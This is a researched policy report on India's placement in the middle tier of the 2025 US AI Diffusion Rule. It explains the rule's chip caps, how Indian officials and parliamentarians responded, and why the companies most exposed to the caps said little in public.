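# India's reaction to its second-tier placement under the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

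## The AI Diffusion Rule and India's place in it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export-control regulation that sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips buyers in each group could import. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, under the formal title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, wrote the rule. Eighteen close US partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, formed the top group and faced few limits. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, formed the bottom group and could buy almost none of these chips. India was in the middle group with most other countries, and its buyers faced caps.

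The caps never stopped a shipment, because in May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. For the four months before that, Indian officials, companies and policy analysts had to plan as if the caps would apply, and their reactions depended a good deal on what they thought the rule allowed. The figure they saw most often, 50,000 chips for the whole of India, was only part of what it allowed.

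### Why chips matter and how export licences work

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the output becomes useful. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips running in parallel. In early 2025, the usual chip for comparison was the H100, from the US company Nvidia. Serving a finished model to users takes the same kind of chips. According to *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, from the US think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), computing power was a bottleneck for every major AI company in every country.

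Chips are convenient to control. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) treats the amount of computation used in training as a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities. It also notes that someone who steals a model's weights can instantly send copies anywhere in the world. Large numbers of chips are harder to move and easier to count, so a government that limits how many are gathered in one place can limit who trains the most capable models.

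The rule builds on an export licensing system that predates the AI boom. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive goods and decides which destinations require a licence for each. Sellers apply to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews applications under a policy announced in advance. A "presumption of approval" means that BIS will normally grant the licence, and a "presumption of denial" means that it will normally refuse. A "licence exception" lets the seller ship without applying if the deal meets certain conditions. US jurisdiction also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so a buyer cannot avoid the controls by ordering from Taiwan.

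Before 2025, US controls on AI chip exports hardly affected India. BIS aimed the first controls, in October 2022, at China. A year later it extended them to more groups of countries that it considered risky, none of which included India. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters now needed a licence or an exception to send the most powerful chips to any country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this as a shift from simple restrictions on China and a few other countries to a framework governing who could import chips, how many, and where they could run them.

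### The three tiers

"Tier one", "tier two" and "tier three" are shorthand for country lists in the regulation. Tier one consisted of twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), three in East Asia (Japan, South Korea and Taiwan), and Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A company there could buy the best chips without a licence once it had certified that it would not transfer them or rent them out in ways the rule prohibited. Its ultimate parent also had to be based in tier one, so an Indian firm's subsidiary in London could not use this exemption.

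Tier three was Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which are listed in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The rule kept the existing strict policy for tier three, with a presumption of denial for orders of any size.

Tier two had no criteria of its own and contained every country that BIS had not put in the other two tiers, so it grouped some very different countries together. *Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, observes that Singapore, a trusted US partner, was in the same tier as Yemen.

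BIS expressed the limits for tier two in a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. The Compute Law Blog gives the regulatory definition as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and the factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. Dividing any TPP limit in the rule by 15,840 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

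### India's five routes to chips

Under an exception for low volumes, a company in India could import up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's certification that it was within its limit. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The White House fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

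For anything larger, an ordinary buyer had to apply for a licence, and the country cap applied. BIS would presume approval until the licences it had granted for India from 2025 to 2027 totalled 790 million TPP, and would refuse applications after that. At 15,840 TPP per H100, the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s. Chips that had reached India before 2025 did not count toward it.

Indian buyers without special status shared a single cap. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, an explainer from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, note that BIS would grant licences first come, first served. One or two large private data-centre projects could therefore have used up the cap, leaving nothing for the other buyers until the end of 2027. To prevent hoarding, BIS required applicants to attach a firm purchase order, and licences generally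 lapsed after a year.

Under the rule, BIS would raise India's cap by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP or just under 100,000 H100s, if the Indian government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The White House described these as arrangements that would align a partner's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The regulation included a list of countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

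The largest allowances were for companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted in advance, known as national validated end users. An Indian company with this status could accumulate chips in India up to a cumulative limit that rose each quarter, from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to 1.58 billion by the end of that year, 4.27 billion by the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS stated that several approved companies could operate in one country, each with its own full allocation.

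BIS estimated how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced model at each date, and set these allocations about 12 months, or one generation, behind. An approved Indian company could therefore have grown very large by Indian standards and still have been about a year behind the frontier. The rule also barred approved companies from training in India, without BIS permission, any closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

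Getting the status would have been difficult. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online copy of the regulatory text, BIS required applicants to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive cloud services, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, report their chip stocks and current customers twice a year, and accept on-site reviews. They also had to show they could prove the chips were still in India, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

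The rule was less clear about the Indian government's role. In one passage, assurances between governments "may be sought" before BIS approves a company. In another, an arrangement between the two governments is a condition of eligibility, and the company may lose its status if either side cancels it. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that Washington would approve so much computing power without a government agreement, and judging by the text, they were probably right. If so, an Indian company's access would have depended on relations between New Delhi and Washington as well as on its own conduct.

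American cloud companies offered a fourth way for chips to reach India. Firms from the United States and tier one could apply for universal validated end user status, which let them build data centres around the world under a single approval. They could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside tier one and the United States, and no more than 7 percent in any one tier-two country. US firms also had to keep at least half in the United States. A cloud company with the equivalent of two million H100s could thus have installed 140,000 in India. A firm that placed the full 7 percent in India and in each of two other tier-two countries would have had 4 percent left for all the rest, so India would have been competing with places like the Gulf states and Malaysia. Indian customers could have rented these chips, but the American owner would have controlled them.

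The fifth route was the older "general" validated end user programme, which BIS has run since 2007. The new regulation kept it, with China and India as the only eligible destinations. It is doubtful that an Indian company could have used it to buy AI chips. Sahu and Rao wrote that its relevance had been unclear since India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, and that the framework did not specify how the old status would interact with the new caps.

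The table shows the main limits as numbers of chips. The last column counts B200s, a newer Nvidia chip with a bit more than twice the H100's processing performance. It uses Sahu and Rao's rate of 43,500 B200s for every 100,000 H100s.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 740 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 in total | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,700 |
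| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,700 | 43,400 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 99,900 | 43,500 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,700 | 117,300 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,700 | 139,100 |

The last column is more realistic for a buyer ordering current hardware in 2025. Because BIS set the limits in processing performance, each new generation of chips would have reduced the number of units India could import, but not the total computing power.

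India's 50,000-chip cap applied only to chips bought under ordinary licences. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company's licensed purchases would count against its host country's allocation. Once the company became a national validated end user, it would get its own allocation and its purchases would stop counting against the country's. Chips installed by American cloud companies would not count against it either. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) adds that small orders were also excluded. The ordinary cap and the 2027 ceiling for one Indian national validated end user would together have come to about 370,000 H100s, not including small orders or chips installed by American cloud companies.

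Still, the 50,000 figure was a reasonable concern. It was what Indian buyers could expect to get, beyond small orders, without special vetting or a deal between governments. Anything above it depended on Washington approving particular companies, and Indian analysts would disagree over how much of that to count. In the short run, the amounts allowed were large compared with what India was building. The IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that subsidises computing power, was aiming at the time for 10,000 to 18,000 chips nationwide, according to Sahu and Rao. The ordinary cap alone would have covered that range several times over in H100s, but would have barely covered its upper end in B200s.

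### Why India was not in tier one

The US government explained the tiers in general terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to reduce the risk that China and other embargoed countries would obtain advanced chips or models by theft or diversion, and it cited reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also wanted US firms to stay in the lead. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in the BIS announcement that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries, while American AI spread more widely. Officials also acknowledged that much of the economic benefit of AI would be lost if trusted companies abroad could not get chips.

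BIS gave two tests for tier one. A country's government had to have measures in place against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its partners. The preamble lists the tier-one countries directly after these tests. BIS did not publish a score for any country. Neither BIS nor the White House mentioned India in announcing the rule, and there is no documented American reason for leaving it out of tier one.

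The remaining explanations are inferences. *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a commentary in The Diplomat, argues that the 18 tier-one countries were allies that had explicitly aligned their China policies with Washington's. This would explain the placement of India, which is a US partner but has no alliance treaty with it and guards its freedom to disagree. It does not explain why tier two also included Poland, a NATO ally, and Lithuania, which had been in an open dispute with Beijing over Taiwan since 2021, so alignment may have been necessary for a place in tier one but was plainly not sufficient.

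India's second-tier placement contrasts with its formal standing in US export law. In 2018 the Commerce Department moved India into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. That move implied that Washington trusted India to protect American technology. In drawing up the 2025 list, Washington either applied a stricter standard to AI chips or was responding to something that had happened since 2018.

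One possible reason for India's placement is a trade in Nvidia chips to Russia. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, used data from two trade-tracking firms to follow shipments by Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai pharmaceutical company. Between April and August 2024, Shreya exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers, worth $300 million, to two Russian trading companies. Specifications were available for 998 of the servers and listed H100 chips. Dell builds that model with eight such chips, so the 998 servers would have held close to 8,000 H100s, about a sixth of what the country cap would later allow India over three years.

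The servers passed through India on their way to Russia. Shipping documents for at least 834 of them listed Malaysia as the country of origin, and Indian import records show 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia between March and August. Dell said it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022. The servers were on American and European lists of restricted goods, but exporting them from India was legal. The same reporting, also published as Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024), described the United States and its European allies as worried about India's growing role as an intermediary.

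The story came out on 27 October 2024, eleven weeks before the rule, and bears directly on the first of the two tests. A government whose laws permit the re-export of H100s to Russia does not, in Washington's sense, have measures in place against diversion. The case is therefore the most plausible specific explanation for India's tier, but it is still a guess. No one in the US government cited it when announcing the rule, and the diversion that BIS did cite was Chinese. Takshashila's analysts mentioned re-exports to Russia only as a possible reason for Washington to tighten India's limits later. Well over a hundred countries were placed in tier two without any such scandal, so India might easily have been placed there anyway.

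### From publication to removal

BIS published the rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January 2025. It had legally taken effect two days earlier, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, which was also the deadline for public comments. Some of the security requirements for data centres were not due to apply until January 2026.

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department issued a press release announcing the rescission and telling its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. It also promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A later section covers the politics of that decision and India's part in it.

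The press release did not legally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a 12 May decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, notes that the department wrote in the web version that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the PDF was correct and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the standing collection of US rules. A year after the press release, the rule was still legally in force, but nobody was enforcing it.

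BIS sent a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) still found no formal rescission of the original rule.

The repeal came on 19 November 2026, 22 months after the Diffusion Rule was published, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed most of the 2025 text, including several licence exceptions and the controls on model weights. BIS kept worldwide US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturers. The Federal Register citation is 91 FR 74970, according to an investors' newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed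 the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The new rule also requires licences for five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, on the grounds that chips might leak from them. India is not one of the five.

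## What the Indian government said and did not say

Indian officials reacted anonymously to the AI Diffusion Rule within three days. On 16 January 2025 the news agency PTI quoted "official sources" in New Delhi in a story published as The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025). The sources said that several ministries, including commerce and electronics, were looking into the rule. "We are evaluating the impact," they said, but did not say what they expected it to be. According to Financial Express' *Govt looking at impact of US curbs on AI chip export* (2025), a senior official gave the same account and linked the evaluation to India's own AI programme.

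Both news outlets called the rule a proposal, although it had already taken effect. The mistake is understandable, since the Biden administration had only days left in office and the next administration could change the rule before any exporter had to comply.

### Taking it up with Trump

Within days, the reported plan had changed from studying the rule to raising it with Washington. Economic Times' *India to take up Biden's AI chip export curbs with Trump govt* reported that this would involve the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs India's AI policy, and Ajit Doval, the national security adviser. They would work within the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a partnership that the two countries' national security advisers had led since 2023. Agarwal (2025) reported the same plan on 20 January, the day Donald Trump took office.

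Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* quotes an unnamed official who had spoken to the Economic Times. The official said that MeitY and the national security adviser "have assessed the implications" and that the rule was "not an immediate crisis", but that India should raise it through iCET, a channel it already had. This is the fullest account of the government's position from those weeks. The official treated the rule as a matter for the two countries' security establishments to settle in private, and did not argue that India belonged in the top tier.

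Other reporters found more anxiety. On 24 January, Das (2025), in *Trump, Biden moves steer India's AI policy*, reported that Indian policymakers were worried about both the chip rule and Stargate, the American AI infrastructure project that Trump had just launched. MeitY was considering its options. Das wrote that India needed its own core technologies in the long run and would rely on diplomacy to address the immediate risk. Analytics India Magazine went a little further, reporting that India was actively seeking revisions to the export policy.

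Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and information technology, reportedly took a similar line in his own name, saying that the government was consulting and would raise the matter with the Trump administration. Later in January he reportedly said that the controls did not worry him. The two remarks are compatible, since he had little to gain from sounding alarmed before asking Washington for better terms, and he was also about to announce that his chip programme had beaten its target.

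On 30 January, Vaishnaw said that the IndiaAI Mission had lined up around 19,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100) from data-centre companies, Outlook Business reported in *IndiaAI Mission Empanels About 19,000 GPUs, Plans to Develop 6-8 LLMs*. The mission's target had been 10,000, for rent to Indian users. He also wanted Indian developers to build six to eight large language models. In the longer term, according to Storyboard18, he wanted India to design and build its own GPU within three to four years, and by January 2026 he was discussing the idea with Nvidia.

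On 7 February Vaishnaw and his junior minister, Jitin Prasada, answered two written questions from Kartikeya Sharma, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. Sharma had asked Vaishnaw when the 10,000 GPUs would arrive. In MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), Vaishnaw replied that qualified bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs, including 15,120 of a higher-precision type, and that 14,461 of the 18,693 were already installed and ready for use. Sharma had asked Prasada about reducing India's dependence on foreign technology. Prasada's reply, MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), covered public language-translation tools, university research hubs and a national programme to build a multilingual model.

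Sharma's questions gave the ministers an easy opportunity to comment on the American rule, then less than four weeks old, but neither did. They talked about self-reliance without mentioning technology denial, a grievance often raised alongside it in Indian debate. The term refers to foreign refusals to sell India sensitive goods, especially after its nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998. The closest they came was Vaishnaw's description of the National Supercomputing Mission, begun in 2015 partly to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

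Public statements on the rule by the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, or the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, are hard to find, although either may have commented in an interview or at an event. The Ministry of External Affairs came close to the subject on 13 February in a reply to the Rajya Sabha, *India's Position Amongst Global Technological Competitors* (2025). Sanjay Kumar Jha had asked how India would stay competitive with the United States and China, and whether it wanted to work more closely with the United States in fields such as software, cybersecurity and AI. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state, answered for the ministry. The TRUST initiative, the India–US technology partnership that took over much of iCET's work, dates from the same month.

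### Two questions in the Lok Sabha

Praniti Shinde and Kalyan Kale, two members of the opposition Congress party, asked MeitY about the American controls in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, and received a written answer on 12 March. The official English text appears in the record of debates as question 2200, "Impact of US export restrictions on AI chips" (Lok Sabha, 2025).

The question had six parts. Shinde and Kale asked whether the government had assessed the impact of the US restrictions on India's AI development, including its access to GPUs and the cost of buying them. They wanted details if it had and reasons if it had not. They also asked how the government would reach its target of 10,000 GPUs, what it was doing to support domestic chip design, and whether it would widen the subsidy for chip designers. Finally, they asked how it would work with global technology companies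 to reduce "potential risks from international regulations".

Prasada answered all six parts together. He began with the principle of "AI for All" and the founding of the IndiaAI Mission. The mission had by then approved ten cloud companies, which were offering 14,517 GPUs at an average of 115 rupees an hour, with the government paying up to 40 percent of the cost. The February figure of 18,693 was for bids from qualified companies, before final approval. He then turned to the 760-billion-rupee semiconductor programme, which had supported 60 design companies. On international cooperation, he listed agreements with Meta, IBM and Microsoft, India's role in the Global Partnership on AI, the Paris summit that India and France had co-chaired, and a French report on AI and cyber risk that an Indian agency had co-signed.

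Prasada's answer does not mention the US controls. He did not say whether the government had assessed them or, if not, why, though an official had told the Economic Times in January that MeitY had assessed them. Prasada was well placed to know, because he was minister of state for both commerce and electronics, the two ministries that PTI's sources had said were studying the rule.

Prasada's failure to address the American rule may not mean much, because he also left the question about widening the chip-design subsidy unanswered and simply described the existing scheme. Much of his reply was standard MeitY text. The "AI for All" opening and the description of the mission had appeared almost word for word in his February reply. Ministers do sometimes answer members directly, however. The question printed just before this one was about the price of imported pulses, and the minister responsible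 answered it in separate parts, saying in one of them that there was no proposal to subsidise exports.

Four months later Asaduddin Owaisi, who leads a Hyderabad-based opposition party, asked a more pointed question. The official text, MeitY's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025), is dated 23 July 2025 and is in Hindi, so the wording here is translated. Owaisi asked whether the government was aware of recent US regulations that classified India under "tier 2" and limited its imports of high-capacity GPUs, and how they might affect Indian AI and related industries. He asked whether the government had contacted the United States about reclassifying or exempting India, and requested details if it had. He also asked how it would keep the regulations from obstructing the IndiaAI Mission.

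Prasada again gave a single reply to all the questions. This time he mentioned the rule, saying in two sentences that the US Commerce Department had issued it on 15 January 2025, with provisions on export control and licensing, and that it was rescinded on 13 May. The rest was about India's AI strategy, its $250 billion technology industry, its place in Stanford University's AI rankings and the seven parts of the IndiaAI Mission. He did not mention India's second-tier placement or say whether India had asked for reclassification or an exemption.

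The second date was also not quite right. On 13 May the Commerce Department had only announced a rescission, and the rule's text was still in US regulations when Prasada replied. The difference hardly mattered to Indian buyers, but it meant that Washington still had to write the replacement it had promised and could put India in any category.

Owaisi could not press the point because his question was "unstarred", a category that gets a written reply and no follow-up questions on the floor. The Lok Sabha's *Bulletin* (2025) lists the reply among 230 of this kind laid on the table that day. Ministers answer starred questions aloud, but the house dealt with only one before interruptions forced it to adjourn at 11.08, eight minutes after it had met.

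### Parliament in 2026

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the cross-party parliamentary committee that oversees MeitY, had a better opportunity to question officials at length. It was studying AI throughout the life of the rule. It heard the ministry's officials on 9 January 2025, four days before the Biden administration announced the caps, and again on 5 March, while Indian companies were still planning for them. It held three more hearings before presenting its report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), to both houses on 30 March 2026.

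The committee studied AI mainly as a domestic matter. Its witnesses came from the department of sports and the ministries of power, defence, home affairs, tourism, culture and civil aviation, among others. The list does not include the ministries of external affairs and commerce, which would normally deal with a foreign government's export controls. The opening pages cover government apps, international rankings and the mission's budget. Computing power takes the largest share of that budget, 45.6 billion rupees out of 103.7 billion. No chapter heading refers to chip imports or US limits, so any discussion of them would come under a general heading, such as the chapter on challenges to adopting AI in India.

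Raghav Chadha, of the opposition Aam Aadmi Party, raised the supply of chips more directly in the Rajya Sabha on 5 February 2026 (Lokmat Times, 2026). Free Press Journal's *'GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion'* reported that he argued India's AI ambitions were limited more by a lack of computing power than by a lack of money or talent. He said the national pool of about 34,000 GPUs was very small for training advanced models. He asked the minister of state for science and technology for targets, timelines and the "geopolitical engagements" that would give India predictable access. The newspaper did not report the minister's answer.

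Chadha blamed rising prices and global supply chains, and by then the US rule had been defunct for almost nine months. But his request for "geopolitical engagements" was a broader version of Owaisi's July question. Both men wanted to know what the government was doing abroad to secure chips, and neither got a public answer. Chadha's GPU figure was also out of date. Digital India's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) had announced it the previous May, and Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that Prasada gave the newer total to the Lok Sabha on 25 March.

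### Why the government said so little

The January reports suggest that the government as a whole was not indifferent to the rule, although its parliamentary replies, taken alone, give that impression. At least two ministries started work on the rule within three days, MeitY shared its concerns with Doval's office, and an official said that India ought to raise the matter even though it was not urgent. These details come from anonymous sources, but several news organisations reported them and their accounts mostly agree. MeitY's parliamentary drafters may still have been indifferent to the rule.

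The change of administration in Washington explains India's restraint in January but little of it after that. India had no reason to quarrel publicly with officials who were leaving within a week, when their successors could amend the rule before the May compliance date. But it was not clear that the new administration would be more generous. On 24 February, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that Trump officials were in early talks about tightening the limits on how many AI chips companies could export worldwide without a licence. Tighter limits would have affected the small orders that Indian universities and start-ups were likely to place. When Prasada answered Shinde and Kale about two weeks later, the danger to India had, if anything, grown, but he still did not mention the rule.

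There is better evidence that the government thought the caps would not affect its own plans for some time. Of the 18,693 GPUs in Vaishnaw's February reply, only 4,232 were not yet installed. If bought under the ordinary country cap, these would have used less than a tenth of it if they were all H100s, or about a fifth if they were all the newer B200s, so a minister could honestly say he was not worried.

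Some of the calm may also have come from misreading the rule. Outlook Business and the Economic Times both described the limit as 50,000 GPUs a year, but that was the total for three years. Hsiao's *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties* gave the limit for tier-two countries as up to 320,000, which was the ceiling for a single specially approved company. MeitY's analysts presumably read the regulation, but members of Parliament and the public were more likely to rely on the newspapers.

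The unnamed official's phrase, "not an immediate crisis", was about right. The caps exceeded what the government needed in January 2025, but not by enough to make the rule harmless through 2027. In April the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, calculated that the controls would start to bind at roughly 17,000 next-generation chips. Between Vaishnaw's February reply and the end of May, the government's pool grew by more than 15,000 GPUs. Many of those were probably in the country already, and not all would have been the most powerful kind, but if they had all been newly imported B200s, they would have used about 70 percent of the ordinary cap in four months. Private companies would also have drawn on the same cap for their own data centres.

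Talks with Washington are the most convincing explanation for the silence in Parliament. The January reports name the channel and the people involved, and by April, according to the Carnegie Endowment, there was "general agreement" that the rule should be revised in light of the TRUST initiative. A government seeking better treatment from a partner does not usually want its requests or its fallback position on the parliamentary record. Doval was also handling the subject, while the parliamentary questions went to MeitY, whose ministers may have had little authority to discuss it.

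Owaisi's question is the main difficulty for this explanation. By July the Trump administration had dropped the rule, so the government could have claimed some credit by saying it had raised the issue, but Prasada did not claim any. India may never have formally requested reclassification, in which case officials either did not act on the intention reported in January or acted on it only informally. Or India may have asked and kept quiet because Washington had promised a replacement rule in which India's place was still undecided. The second seems somewhat more likely because Doval's office was involved early, but Prasada's two sentences are consistent with both.

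## How Indian industry responded

Most of Indian industry's public comment on the AI Diffusion Rule came from Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA), a trade body for chip and electronics companies. The companies planning to buy the most chips said very little. Within days of the announcement, Chandak had given reporters a fuller assessment of the caps than ministers gave Parliament over the next six months.

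### The chip association's view

In a statement in Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls* (2025), Chandak said the controls "may not significantly impact India" in the short term, when the government's AI mission wanted only a little over 10,000 GPUs. He was more worried about data centres needing several hundred thousand GPUs. CIO Insider's *India's AI hardware plans Could be Challenged by Planned Ban on Exporting* (2025) reported his warning that companies might have to delay or shrink these projects, which would favour global companies over Indian ones. He thought smaller installations would still leave room for experiments and some model development.

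He was blunter in India Seatrade News' *US tightens chip exports*, where he called the policy "a double-edged sword" and predicted that the limit "would soon become a deterrent" to Indian companies with larger plans. He said that "one representation has already been made to MeitY", but the article does not identify who made it or what it asked for. The ministry had therefore received at least one representation by July, when Jitin Prasada told Parliament in two sentences that the rule had been issued and withdrawn.

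Chandak hoped that Indian companies would become national validated end users, the pre-approved buyers with the largest allowances. He argued that India neither re-exported computing chips nor was a centre for making advanced ones, and that Nvidia and AMD had large design centres there and had committed to supporting the country. His claim about re-exports was weakened by a Bloomberg report, less than three months earlier, on the Mumbai drug company's server exports to Russia. By contrast, an article in Business Standard said that this kind of trade had alarmed American officials, and that Indian firms would find approval easier if New Delhi stopped leaks to Russia, China and Iran.

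Chandak also seems to have misread part of the rule. He described 100,000 chips in 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 as limits for India, and said India needed the national approval to import AI chips. Those figures were ceilings for a single approved company, and other buyers could still apply for ordinary licences, the route a mid-sized Indian operator was most likely to use. Business Standard also overlooked these licences when it told readers that any firm wanting more than 1,700 chips a year would need the special status.

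Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the IT company HCL, was much angrier and compared the rule to the old controls on space and atomic technology. According to KNN India's *U.S. AI Chip Export Restrictions Threaten India’s AI & Tech Growth* (2025), he wanted the Indian government to raise its support for chip design from 300 million rupees to between 500 million and 1.5 billion, and thought India might produce its own equivalent of Nvidia or AMD within ten years.

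### Nasscom and the large buyers

No report mentions an Indian company or trade association among those that filed comments on the rule, though one may have filed without publicity. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 67 public comments by 17 May 2025. American chip companies lobbied openly against the rule. On 15 April their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, urged BIS to "rethink" it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

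Reliance, Tata, Yotta, E2E Networks and CtrlS do not appear to have taken a public position either. Nor do the two main US–India trade lobbies, the US–India Business Council and the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum. Outlook Business listed Reliance, Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E as companies at risk but quoted none of them. Yotta was advertising its capacity at the time, and on 17 February it announced that it had committed 9,216 GPUs, 8,192 of them H100s, to the government's pool (Yotta, 2025).

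Nasscom, the main association of India's technology companies, did not mention the American chip rule in its April or May policy newsletters. The April issue (Nasscom, 2025) covers data-protection rules, sales tax, e-commerce and a meeting with tax officials about foreign cloud providers. The May issue reports the first meeting of a new group for the data-centre industry, held on 4 April, six weeks before exporters had to comply with the caps. Eleven companies attended, including CtrlS, Tata Communications, Amazon's cloud business and Google, and Nasscom listed their shared concerns as power, telecoms and tax.

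That group's membership may help explain the silence. The rule would have limited Amazon and Google in India, but less than their Indian competitors, so a joint position would have been awkward. Indian companies may also have thought it pointless to lobby against a regulation that the new administration was expected to change, or preferred to leave the lobbying to Nvidia, which was already attacking the rule in public. Nasscom may also have commented in January, before the period these newsletters cover.

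### Who stood to lose

Operators planning very large data centres had the most at stake. Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, was planning a one-gigawatt AI data centre with Nvidia at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Hsiao reported that Reliance meant to build India's largest AI data centre within 24 months, using Nvidia's new GB200 systems. He also cited Sajai Singh, a lawyer at JSA Advocates & Solicitors, who thought that limited supply could still keep Reliance's digital arm, Jio, from expanding after it got its first chips, and that licensing would add cost and delay.

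The rule also put colocation operators at risk. They build halls with power and cooling and rent space to other companies for their servers, so they need tenants who can import chips. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis expected the rule to damage the business case of operators with many projects in tier-two countries, including India. It thought total chip shipments might hardly fall, because American cloud companies would take over much of the demand.

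Start-ups mostly rent chips, so they would not have had to deal with BIS. They had benefited from competition among suppliers. E2E Networks, for example, bid 170 rupees an hour, before any government subsidy, for an H100 whose market price the ministry put at 480, according to a price list in MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). If licences had run out, companies with chips already in India would have had less reason to bid so low. Firms training their own models would have noticed first. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up with government backing, trained its leading models on thousands of imported H100s, according to Business Today.

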